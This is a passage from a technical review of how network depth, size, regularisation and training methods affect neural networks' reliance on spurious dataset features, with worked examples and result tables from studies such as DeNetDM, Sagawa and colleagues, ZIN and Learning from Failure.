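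In joint training, the loss function can also determine which model or branch learns the bias. The extra loss in Mixed Capacity Ensembles favours giving colour to the small model. DeNetDM has no such term, and its loss is the same whether the deep branch uses colour, the shallow branch uses it, or they share it equally. Which branch ends up using colour therefore depends on what each branch learns first. This is also consistent with the unpredictable outcome when the branches have equal depth.

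It is harder to explain why the deep branch should be the one that learns colour. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues argue that the gap between colour and digit decodability is wider in the deep branch, so that branch specialises in colour and the shallow one learns the digit. This resembles the economic argument that people should specialise in what they do relatively well. But gradient descent does not compare the branches' relative strengths. Each branch follows its own gradient, and before training the shallow branch represented both features better.

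The linear example from the discussion of depth does not resolve this. In that model, the time needed to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its strength at every depth. If both features start with equal weights within each branch, the branch that learns colour faster will also learn shape faster. The branches can therefore separate the two features only if depth hinders the learning of shape in particular, as the probes suggest it does in nonlinear networks. That would explain why the deep branch does not use shape, but not why the shallow branch uses colour so little.

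TinyBERT, the smaller network in the two-stage recipe, should also learn little of the core feature, whereas DeNetDM's shallow branch has to learn it. A network with few layers and many parameters could therefore suit DeNetDM but be a poor choice for the two-stage recipe.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests another way to reconcile the findings. It compares networks trained on data with and without the correlation, and measures how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy on clean data. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the bias feature, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the core feature. An early layer can therefore serve as a bias model, as in Ghaddar and colleagues' method, even though the complete deep network is more biased than a separate shallow one. The balance between these two effects varied enough that the paper recommends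 choosing remedies for each dataset and architecture.

A direct test would train one deep and one shallow network on the same data under several conditions: the shallow one trained alone and then frozen, both trained jointly, and both trained jointly with an extra loss on one or the other. DeNetDM's ablations vary the depth and size of the branches but not these conditions.

### Later methods that do not rely on depth

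Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues name two limits of their method. With several bias features, the differences in decodability between branches may become too small to separate them, and the method's dependence on architecture may require elaborate tuning. Two members of the group, Kappiyath and Chaudhuri, later addressed the problem of several biases with other colleagues. Their method, *Sebra* (2025), does not use depth and ranks training examples by the order in which a single network learns them. They also describe using a limited-capacity model to find the bias as a popular strategy that works well for one bias but has difficulty with several.

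Sebra records an example's rank and removes the example from training once the network gives its correct label a probability above a threshold. The network then has to find another feature for the remaining examples. Sebra gives more weight to those the network already predicts fairly well, so that the network learns one feature at a time. A final model learns from pairs of examples chosen according to their ranks.

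Kappiyath and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. They compared each ranking with the known order of the groups, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Ranking by the order of ordinary training scored 0.12, removing learned examples raised the score to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, versus 33.2% for ordinary training. They did not include DeNetDM in the comparison.

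Other recent methods also obtain a bias model without making it shallower or smaller. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes a method that searches a trained network for a less biased subnetwork. When no bias labels are available, the method trains a second network with the same architecture for a single epoch on CelebA and uses its predictions as a substitute for the labels. The resulting subnetworks did significantly better than the original network on an unbiased test set.

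*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) uses a 121-layer bias model to correct a main model with 18 or 50 layers. Large bias models tend to memorise the examples that conflict with the bias, and the method avoids this by never showing the bias model the real training images. It trains an image generator on the biased dataset, then trains the bias model on 1,000 generated images per class, nearly all of which show the bias. The deeper network again learns the bias, but because of its training data rather than its depth.

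Ciranni and colleagues also report beating DeNetDM by 7.45 points on BFFHQ, with 83.15% against 75.70%. The DeNetDM figure has the same mean and standard deviation as in the original paper, so they appear to have copied it without rerunning the method. They list it as an average over aligned and conflicting images, but the DeNetDM group tested only on conflicting ones. On conflicting images, the better of Ciranni and colleagues' two variants scored 74.67%, about a point below DeNetDM, a difference well within the variation between runs.

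## Whether larger models rely more on bias features

Methods that pair a small network with a large one are based on the assumption that size or depth changes how much a network relies on a bias feature. Training the same architecture at several sizes on the same data tests this assumption. On Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, deeper networks relied more on the bias feature. On real images and text, the effect depends on how the network is trained, and two often-cited studies seem to contradict each other.

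### Larger models with reweighted groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger models did worse on the worst group. Instead of using ordinary training, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that every group counted equally. This reweighting requires group labels. In Waterbirds, it gives each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 62 times the weight of each of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

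The CelebA experiment used ten-layer ResNets trained at widths from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiment used a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 whose output passed through up to 10,000 random ReLU units to a linear classifier, which was the only part trained. It therefore varied the size of the classifier while the image features stayed the same.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. An overparameterised model is one with more than enough parameters to fit every training example.

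| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, overparameterised | Ordinary training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4 | below 40 | below 50 |
| Waterbirds | 73.4 | 57.6 at best | about 56 |

Average accuracy improved with size in both datasets. Reweighting greatly helped the small models, but the largest ones did about as badly with it as with ordinary training. The experiment shows that extra capacity can cancel the benefit of reweighting, but it doesn't show that extra capacity makes a model more biased under ordinary training.

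### Memorising the smaller group

The best small models still made mistakes on their training data, including on 12.4% of the examples in the worst group in CelebA. The large models made no training mistakes but failed on new examples from the same group, so they must have memorised the rare training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues propose that an overparameterised model tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. They reproduced the effect with 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them bias-aligned, in which the core feature was much noisier than the bias feature. At the noise levels they chose, a rule based on the core feature alone gets about 16% of the examples wrong, so a model using it would have to memorise about 480. A rule based on the bias feature fails only on the 300 conflicting examples, so it leaves fewer to memorise. When the groups are balanced,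 the bias rule fails on 1,500 examples, and larger models did better on the worst group.

They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Each input has one core value, one bias value and many noise values. With enough noise values, the classifier can correct its answer on one training example without affecting any other, but each correction makes its weights larger. The total squared weight grows with the number of conflicting examples if the classifier uses the bias feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. When at most one example in 2,001 is conflicting and the bias feature has little noise, worst-group accuracy is at most a third. Without the noise values, this accuracy can exceed three quarters.

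The proof also explains why reweighting stops working. Once a linear classifier can fit every example, long training without regularisation leads to the solution with the widest margin between the classes, whatever weights the examples have. Removing examples does change that solution, so Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then did better on average and in the worst group. On CelebA, a large model had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten points higher than the best small model with reweighting.

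This account applies only when the core feature is noisy, so it cannot explain every case of bias. In Colored MNIST, when colour matches the label in 99% of training images, a network that used colour would have to memorise the other 600 images, while one that used shape would have to memorise almost none. Networks still rely heavily on colour, probably because they learn it sooner.

### Why another study found no harm

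In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training without group labels. They varied the depth of ResNet, VGG and BERT models and the width of ResNet-18, MobileNet and BERT, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The tasks were Waterbirds, two versions of CelebA, and MNLI with negation words as the bias feature.

Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any of these settings. For models trained from random initial weights, size made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy. Among pretrained models, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and MNLI but stayed flat on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18.

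Most of the disagreement about model size comes from the use of reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues also found that, with ordinary training, size made little difference to performance on the worst group, because there was no reweighting for the extra capacity to cancel.

Size sometimes helped because a larger pretrained network usually starts with better features for recognising birds. By contrast, all the Waterbirds classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues used the features of one ResNet-18. A network that recognises birds better makes fewer mistakes in every group, even if the background influences it as much as before, so the improvement alone doesn't show that larger networks rely less on the background.

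Regularisation matters mainly when combined with reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on squared weights, their large reweighted models could no longer fit every training example, and worst-group accuracy improved. Greater width still did some harm on CelebA, but greater size now seemed to help on Waterbirds. The same penalty did not help models trained without reweighting. Pham and colleagues used only a weak penalty for their image models, so strong regularisation does not explain why greater size did not harm those models.

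The training method also mattered more than model size. Pham and colleagues compare worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 39.5% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO, which uses group labels.

### Regularisation in ordinary training

Without reweighting, regularisation can increase reliance on a bias feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression on inputs with a core part and a bias part, where the label depends only on the core part. It measures reliance on the bias part by replacing the core part with one from an unrelated example and calculating the covariance between the model's output on the resulting input and the original label.

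With no penalty and enough data, this covariance is close to zero. A penalty on squared weights raises it, because two moderate weights on correlated inputs are penalized less than one large weight. Suppose the core and bias parts are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the label equals the core value. With unlimited data, the weights are as follows.

| Penalty | Core weight | Bias weight | Covariance | Bias weight / core weight |
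|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The covariance eventually falls, but only because a strong penalty shrinks every output. The bias feature's relative influence keeps growing, which is what matters when a classifier uses only the sign of the output. This fits the finding that strong regularisation did not help ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA.

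Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, under some conditions on the data, the penalty that gives the lowest test error lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. Choosing the penalty on test data with the same correlation therefore favours some reliance on the bias feature.

To study overparameterisation, they used a model with a fixed layer of random units and a trained output layer. If it has many more units than training examples, it makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

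(2d/μ₁²) × (μ̃²/n + λ/p),

where 2d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the number of units and λ the penalty the researchers set. The quantities μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the activation function. Even if λ is zero, the first term remains and acts as a hidden penalty. In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, it was about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and the model relied on the bias feature. For a nearly linear activation it was about 0.005, and there was hardly any reliance.

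The number of units appears only in the second term. If λ is zero, adding units to a model that is already very wide does not change the penalty. The theory therefore explains why an overparameterised model can be biased when plain linear regression is not, but does not predict that its bias keeps growing with size. It also leaves out features that a network learns in its earlier layers.

### Features that a network has but does not use

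A network that misclassifies conflicting examples may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested it on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

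| Training images with the usual background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained only on birds against a grey background reached 95.5%. Even the network that had never seen a bird in unusual surroundings could therefore recognise birds almost as well when there was no misleading background.

To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues discard the last layer and train a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They leave the rest of the network unchanged. CivilComments, in the last row, is the dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments.

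| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These results are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. On these benchmarks, much of the bias evidently comes from how the last layer weights the features.

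The pretrained network might have learned about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 from scratch. Each training image placed an easy digit, the bias feature, above a harder image, the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier could still decode the harder image from the last layer when that image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much less well when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label only 95% or 99% of the time, all three kinds of image were easy to decode.

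*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* shows that a network can learn only part of a distinction that a bias feature already provides. In its training images, each digit appeared with photographs of one kind of vehicle and one kind of animal, such as cars and cats. The network therefore needed the photograph to tell cars from cats, but could use the digit to tell cars from trucks. On images that paired digits and photographs freely, its accuracy was 49.2% before the last layer was retrained and 68.1% afterwards, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Even before retraining, it told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, a distinction it could not have learned from the digit.

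A small and a large model may therefore differ in worst-group accuracy because the small one lacks the core feature, or because it has the feature but gives it too little weight. Retraining the last layer of both models on balanced data would help to distinguish these explanations, but the size comparisons of Sagawa and Pham did not include this test.

### Removing units is not the same as shrinking the network

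Removing the right units may be enough to correct a biased network that already contains the core feature. The method in *Bias In, Bias Out?* attaches a switch to every neuron or convolutional filter and learns which ones to turn off, while the original weights stay fixed. The loss gives more weight to conflicting examples and penalizes how much a second classifier can learn about the bias feature from the remaining activations.

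On a version of MNIST where the background colour matched the digit in 99.7% of training images, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 66.1% to 90.8% after the method removed 35% of the parameters. On CelebA, it removed about two thirds of the parameters and raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%, although it had to estimate the bias labels.

The researchers compared this with two standard ways to shrink a trained network. Removing filters at random quickly reduced accuracy. Removing those with the smallest weights reduced it more slowly, but never improved on the original network. The improvement therefore came from which units were removed, not from having fewer parameters.

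A smaller network trained from scratch has to learn its features from the same biased data, and may learn the easy bias feature first, just as the large network did. The selected subnetwork instead keeps core features that the large network has already learned, so its success is not evidence that small networks are less biased.

Weighting the conflicting examples more heavily accounted for most of the improvement over a plain search for switches. When colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, the plain search reached 91.9% accuracy. Adding the weights raised this to 96.0%, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 96.1%. Reweighting may work better here than in the overparameterised models of Sagawa and colleagues because a network that can only turn whole units on or off is less able to memorise individual examples.

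The method can only find a subnetwork that exists. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 95% aligned examples, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4%. With 99% aligned examples, average accuracy fell from 26.9% to 23.1% and varied widely between runs. On digits with two background colours, accuracy on examples where both colours were misleading rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%.

### When a strong bias helps a deeper model

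Depth can also determine whether a network stops relying on a bias feature it has already learned. *When Data Imbalance Helps* describes small transformers that had to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The bias feature was whether the largest number was odd or even. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs that at some point classified every conflicting test example correctly. An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the input to combine.

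| Model | Bias feature right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

The proposed explanation is "shortcut saturation". Once the model has learned the bias feature, aligned examples produce hardly any error, so conflicting examples dominate the gradient. A second layer then gives the model the capacity to learn the core feature. In the two-layer, two-head model at 90%, conflicting examples produced a gradient 16.8 times as large as aligned examples did.

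But the ratio was also 8.8 in the one-layer, one-head model, which never escaped the bias. If these are average gradients per example, we would expect a ratio of about 9, because the total gradients of the two groups balance once a network has fully learned the bias feature. A larger gradient from conflicting examples is therefore not enough by itself for a model to escape the bias. The researchers describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

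In the 50% column, unlike in the others, the bias feature carries no information, so failure means that the model did not learn the core feature at all, rather than that it preferred the bias feature.

With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head model reached perfect accuracy at 90%, but 15 of those 21 later lost it. Depth did not always help. In another task, the model had to find the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the largest number was again the bias feature. A one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 27% for the best two-layer model.

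### Language and vision-language models

For large pretrained models, the best evidence on size comes from comparing many published models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text descriptions. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and received no further training. The researchers used ImageNet to measure general accuracy, CelebA to test for a single bias feature, and UrbanCars to test for two.

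The first two rows of the table show rank correlations, which are 1 if the order of the models by size matches their order by accuracy and 0 if the two are unrelated. The last row comes from 26 comparisons of models that differed only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with parameter count | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
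| Average change with a larger model (percentage points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Across all models, larger ones did better on CelebA, but this advantage disappeared when only size differed. The advantage probably came from other properties that larger models tend to have, such as more training data. On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and the smaller one in 13, so the average fall does not reflect a consistent trend.

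Training data seemed to matter more. Models trained on one curated set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered pairs. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, although these averages also cover different architectures. Worst-group accuracy can also be low because a model tends to predict one type of car whatever the background, so it doesn't measure only reliance on the bias features.

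*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on image questions covering 124 real-world spurious patterns, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

Larger language models do seem to use their knowledge better. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also prompted each model for each river's length separately, to check whether it had enough knowledge to answer. The possible shortcuts were the order of the names, how well known each river was, and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". They then selected questions so that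 each shortcut, and the model's own figures, pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of one another.

The order of the options was the strongest of the three shortcuts in every model, and in most small and medium-sized models it had more effect than the model's own figures. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured. The largest models were about 1.5 times as likely to be right when their own figures gave the right answer, a stronger effect than in smaller models. Fame had a weaker effect, a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25, but it persisted at all sizes.

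Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but answered the comparisons less accurately. A simple classifier that used only the shortcuts predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own figures did. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to use their figures when these were reliable, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed no such pattern. Asking the models to reason step by step made all of them use their figures more and narrowed the gap between sizes. As with the biased image networks, the smaller models had useful information that they often did not use. But Lehmann and colleagues compared models from several families, so differences in training may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

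## When depth or capacity isolates the wrong feature

Comparisons across model sizes do not show that either small or large networks generally rely more on bias features. Methods that separate features by depth or capacity therefore depend on three more specific assumptions. First, the bias feature must be easier to learn than the core feature for the networks involved. Second, there must be a size, or a pair of depths, at which one network learns the bias feature but little of the core feature, and the user must be able to find it. Third, once the method has removed the bias feature, the main model must rely on the core feature and not on another bias.

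### One training set, two futures

We cannot even tell from the training data whether the easy feature is the one to remove. Suppose each of 10,000 images shows a 0 or a 1 in red or green and has one of two labels. Shape predicts the correct label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%, and shape and colour are independent given the label.

| Clues that point to the right label | Images |
|---|---|
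| Shape and colour | 6,375 |
| Colour only | 2,125 |
| Shape only | 1,125 |
| Neither | 375 |

In one possible future, shape is still right 75% of the time, but colour is right only 10% of the time. In another, colour is still right 85% of the time, but shape is right only 10% of the time. Both futures are compatible with the same 10,000 images, so a method that uses only these images and their labels produces the same model either way, apart from random variation between runs. A model that relies on shape will score 75% in the first future and 10% in the second, while one that relies on colour will score 10% and 85%. Any rule based on these two clues, including one that combines them, scores at most about 55% in the worse of its two futures.

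The proportions come from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which describes two processes that could have produced them. In both, half the images come from one source and half from another. In the first process, shape determines the label except for 25% random errors, and colour matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 90% from the other. In the second, colour determines the label except for 15% errors, and shape matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 70% from the other. When the sources are pooled, the two processes produce statistically identical data.

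Lin and colleagues prove that this extends beyond the example. For any pooled data of this kind, some other process would give the same distribution of inputs and labels but have different stable features, by which they mean the direct causes of the label. A method can choose between the two processes only with further information or an assumption.

They also trained several methods on coloured digits from each process. The unstable clue matched the label in only 10% of the test images. Learning from Failure (Nam and colleagues) gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. EIIL uses a biased model to divide the images into artificial sources, then looks for features that are stable across them. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) also looks for stable features, but the researchers gave it the actual source of each image. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

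| Method | Shape determines the label | Colour determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with the true sources | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM, which is told the source of each example, did well on both datasets. Knowing the sources makes the problem easy, because the unstable clue is the one whose reliability differs between sources. EIIL succeeded when its assumption about the biased model was right and did far worse than guessing when it was wrong.

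Other recorded facts, such as when or where someone took a photograph, can sometimes replace the sources. Lin and colleagues tested this on CelebA with smiling as the label and gender as the bias feature. Their method was not given gender but could use other attributes, such as age and glasses, to divide the images. Its accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as for ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using gender itself. The extra information must add nothing about the label once the stable features are known, and the reliability of every unstable feature must vary with it.

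Depth and capacity affect which feature a given network learns more easily, but they do not indicate which feature defines the label. Lin and colleagues point out that the methods of Nam and of Sanh both assume that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the bias feature. *DeNetDM* reverses the roles of the deep and shallow networks but makes the same kind of assumption. Its final model uses the feature that the deep branch does not pick up, whether or not that feature defines the label.

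### When the easy feature defines the label

Swapping the two features' roles can test whether the bias feature is easier to learn. Nam and colleagues did this with ordinary training on data where 99% of the examples were bias-aligned. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, with digit and colour correlated in both cases. They did the same with objects and image corruptions. The table shows accuracy in per cent on test images without the correlation.

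| Feature to predict | Correlated feature | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Object | Corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Corruption | Object | 98.34 | 99.62 |

The correlation greatly lowered accuracy in one direction and barely affected it in the other. Nam and colleagues call a bias "malignant" if it lowers accuracy on such test images and "benign" if it does not. With a benign bias, the loss fell at almost the same rate on aligned and conflicting examples, so the network did not go through an early phase of relying on the wrong feature.

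A method that discards easy features would do damage when the easy feature is the one the task needs. Someone who wants to detect fog on a camera lens needs the feature that a correction for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is designed to remove. Similarly, if colour always gives the right label in a dataset of coloured digits, a small model that has learned colour gets every example right, including those where the digit is misleading. Combining the two models in a product of experts then leaves the main model hardly any error to learn from.

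If the labels contain errors, the main model can learn the wrong feature. Suppose that a frozen small model has learned colour from the 10,000 images and assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label that colour indicates. The pushes towards and away from colour then cancel, but the main model still learns shape because shape is right three times out of four, which leaves a net push towards it. The correction works if colour stops predicting the label, but if shape does, the corrected model scores 10%, whereas an uncorrected model that followed colour would have scored 85%.

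Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs human knowledge of whether the bias behaves as they observed, which they call a "yes/no type of knowledge". Answering that question takes much less work than labelling every image, but it still requires knowledge about the task. A user who gets the answer wrong will not notice the mistake on test data that resemble the training data.

### Easy for which network?

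Even a correct answer may hold for only one of the two networks. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) used a version of Biased MNIST with seven bias features, including the digit's position in the image. Each feature matched the digit in 70% of the training images. An ordinary convolutional network hardly used position. Depending on the training method, its accuracy was 2.2 to 8.7 percentage points higher for digits in their usual position than for the rest. Adding layers that also receive each pixel's coordinates widened the gap to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

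An ordinary convolutional network would therefore be a poor bias model for a main network that receives coordinates. It would miss the position bias, so the main network could still rely on that bias. The same problem can arise whenever the small and large models differ in more than size, as a bag-of-words model and BERT do.

How easily a network learns a feature also depends on how many examples contain it. In the theory of Lim and colleagues, a linear network learns the features of large clusters of examples first. If a watermark appears on one image in a thousand, a network may learn it after the core feature, even if the watermark is trivially simple. A bias model's training set of 2,000 examples would contain about two such images.

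There may also be no suitable network size. To isolate colour on Colored MNIST, a network would have to be large enough to recognise colour but too small to learn shape. Removing layers cannot produce such a network, because Dagaev and colleagues' small network had no hidden layer and still reached 0.908 accuracy on ordinary digits. Separation on this dataset must therefore come from the order of learning or from the way the two networks train together. Size works better when the core feature is far more complex than the bias, as in the 200-class photographs that the same small network could barely classify.

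Clark and colleagues acknowledge that dataset biases are not guaranteed to be simple. They argue that most known ones are, and that complex biases should matter less because models are less likely to learn them. This is reasonable for ordinary training, but less so once the method has removed the easiest clue, because a fairly complex bias may then be the next easiest thing to learn. Large datasets can also lead models to rely on complex biases. In the experiment by Marty and colleagues, networks moved from digit shape to memorised watermarks as the amount of data grew. A small model would have missed the watermarks because they were harder to learn than the core feature.

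### Choosing the size without bias labels

Even when a suitable setting exists, the user still has to recognise it. Suppose one candidate model gets 100% of the aligned examples right and 45% of the conflicting ones, while another gets 92% and 85%. On validation data with 1% conflicting examples, the first model has the higher accuracy, at 99% to 92%. If half the examples are conflicting, the second model has the higher accuracy, at 88.5% to 72.5%. Choosing a setting on data that resemble the training set therefore tends to favour the biased model.

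Shrestha and colleagues measured how much results depend on the way validation scores weight the groups. They trained each method with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then picked the best model under each of seven weightings, which ranged from a stronger bias than in the training data to a reversed one. For most methods, accuracy on blond men in CelebA varied widely with the weighting. The two methods that varied least did no better than ordinary training.

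Learning from Failure shows how much can depend on one setting. It trains two networks of the same architecture at the same time. For the biased one, the method multiplies each example's usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for p = 0.9 and 0.20 for p = 0.1, so the network concentrates on what it already gets right. The weight of each example for the other network is

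biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + other network's loss).

On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, this raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. Accuracy was 49.9% when the biased network used an ordinary loss (q = 0), so the whole gain depended on q being nonzero.

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7 throughout, a value they took from earlier work on wrong labels. On CelebA, they reported that accuracy averaged over the four groups rose from 70.3% to 84.2%. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce this result. In their runs, q = 0.7 gave 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others. With the best value, q = 0.1, the method scored 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training. Restricting a model by size or depth replaces q with another setting that must also be chosen.

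The next table lists the data researchers used to choose important settings in five methods that limit or place the bias model by size, depth, layer or training data.

| Method | Setting | Data used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Capacity Ensembles (Clark and colleagues) | Weight of the small model's loss | Data resembling most of the challenge tests, but not HANS |
| *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues) | Settings for the deep and shallow branches | A small balanced validation set with bias labels |
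| Ghaddar and colleagues | Layer for the bias classifier | Partly the challenge tests |
| Tiwari and Shenoy | Position of the auxiliary network | For BAR, images with the training bias; for stacked images, data that favoured the intended feature |
| Utama and colleagues | Number of examples and passes | Training data, with target ranges for accuracy and confidence |

Three of the five relied on bias labels or on data without the training bias, and Tiwari and Shenoy did so in one experiment. None of these methods needs a bias label for every training image, which reduces labeling work. But the claim that they need no bias labels holds only for training. Someone preparing a balanced validation set has to know the bias and find examples that contradict it.

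How much this weakens the results depends on how the researchers used the data. Clark and colleagues' gain on HANS does not depend on tuning for that test. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues describe their tuning as extensive, so their comparison with ordinary training also measures the value of the labelled validation set. A fairer comparison would give the same labelled examples to a simpler method, such as retraining the last layer. Utama and colleagues' approach comes closest to working without this information, but they still set their target ranges by assuming that a moderately accurate model has learned mostly biases.

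### When another bias takes over

Even a well-chosen correction may leave the main model with a different bias. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) called this the "Whac-a-Mole" problem after they found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. In UrbanCars, one of their datasets, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found the same pattern on UrbanCars with Just Train Twice. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the gap caused by the background, but it widened the gap caused by the nearby object to 16.4 percentage points.

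Alavi explains this with a linear classifier trained on unlimited data, where all the clues are independent given the label. Each clue adds ln(r/(1 − r)) to a total if it points to the right label and subtracts the same amount if it points to the wrong one, where r is how often the clue is right in training. The classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the core feature is right 80% of the time, the background 95% and the nearby object 90%. They then add or subtract 1.4, 2.9 and 2.2 respectively. The table shows the total for images whose core feature points to the right label.

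| Misleading clues | No correction | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Background | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Object | 2.1 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Both | −3.8 | −0.8 | 1.4 |

Before the correction, a helpful background outweighs a misleading object. Without the background, the classifier gets these images wrong. The object's weight does not change in this calculation, yet the worst total improves from −3.8 to −0.8. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more bias features never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy for individual groups.

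Experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second bias feature alongside the background, and removed each one by training a ResNet-50 on edited images. Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Removing both gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%.

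These corrections edited the images instead of using a small model, so they do not measure how many biases a small model captures at once. If several biases are easy to learn, it may capture all of them. If one is much easier than the rest, the small model may learn only that one, and the others will remain for the main model to learn.

Informative examples also become scarce when a dataset has several biases. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had to tell cats from dogs while four artificial clues each matched the label in 95% of images. All four clues are misleading in about six images per million (0.05⁴), so a training set of 8,000 would be expected to contain 0.05 such images. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ordinary training and 0.2% with Just Train Twice. Any correction that upweights the examples a bias model gets wrong would face the same shortage. Replacing all four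 clues with random ones raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that the network could achieve from the animals alone.

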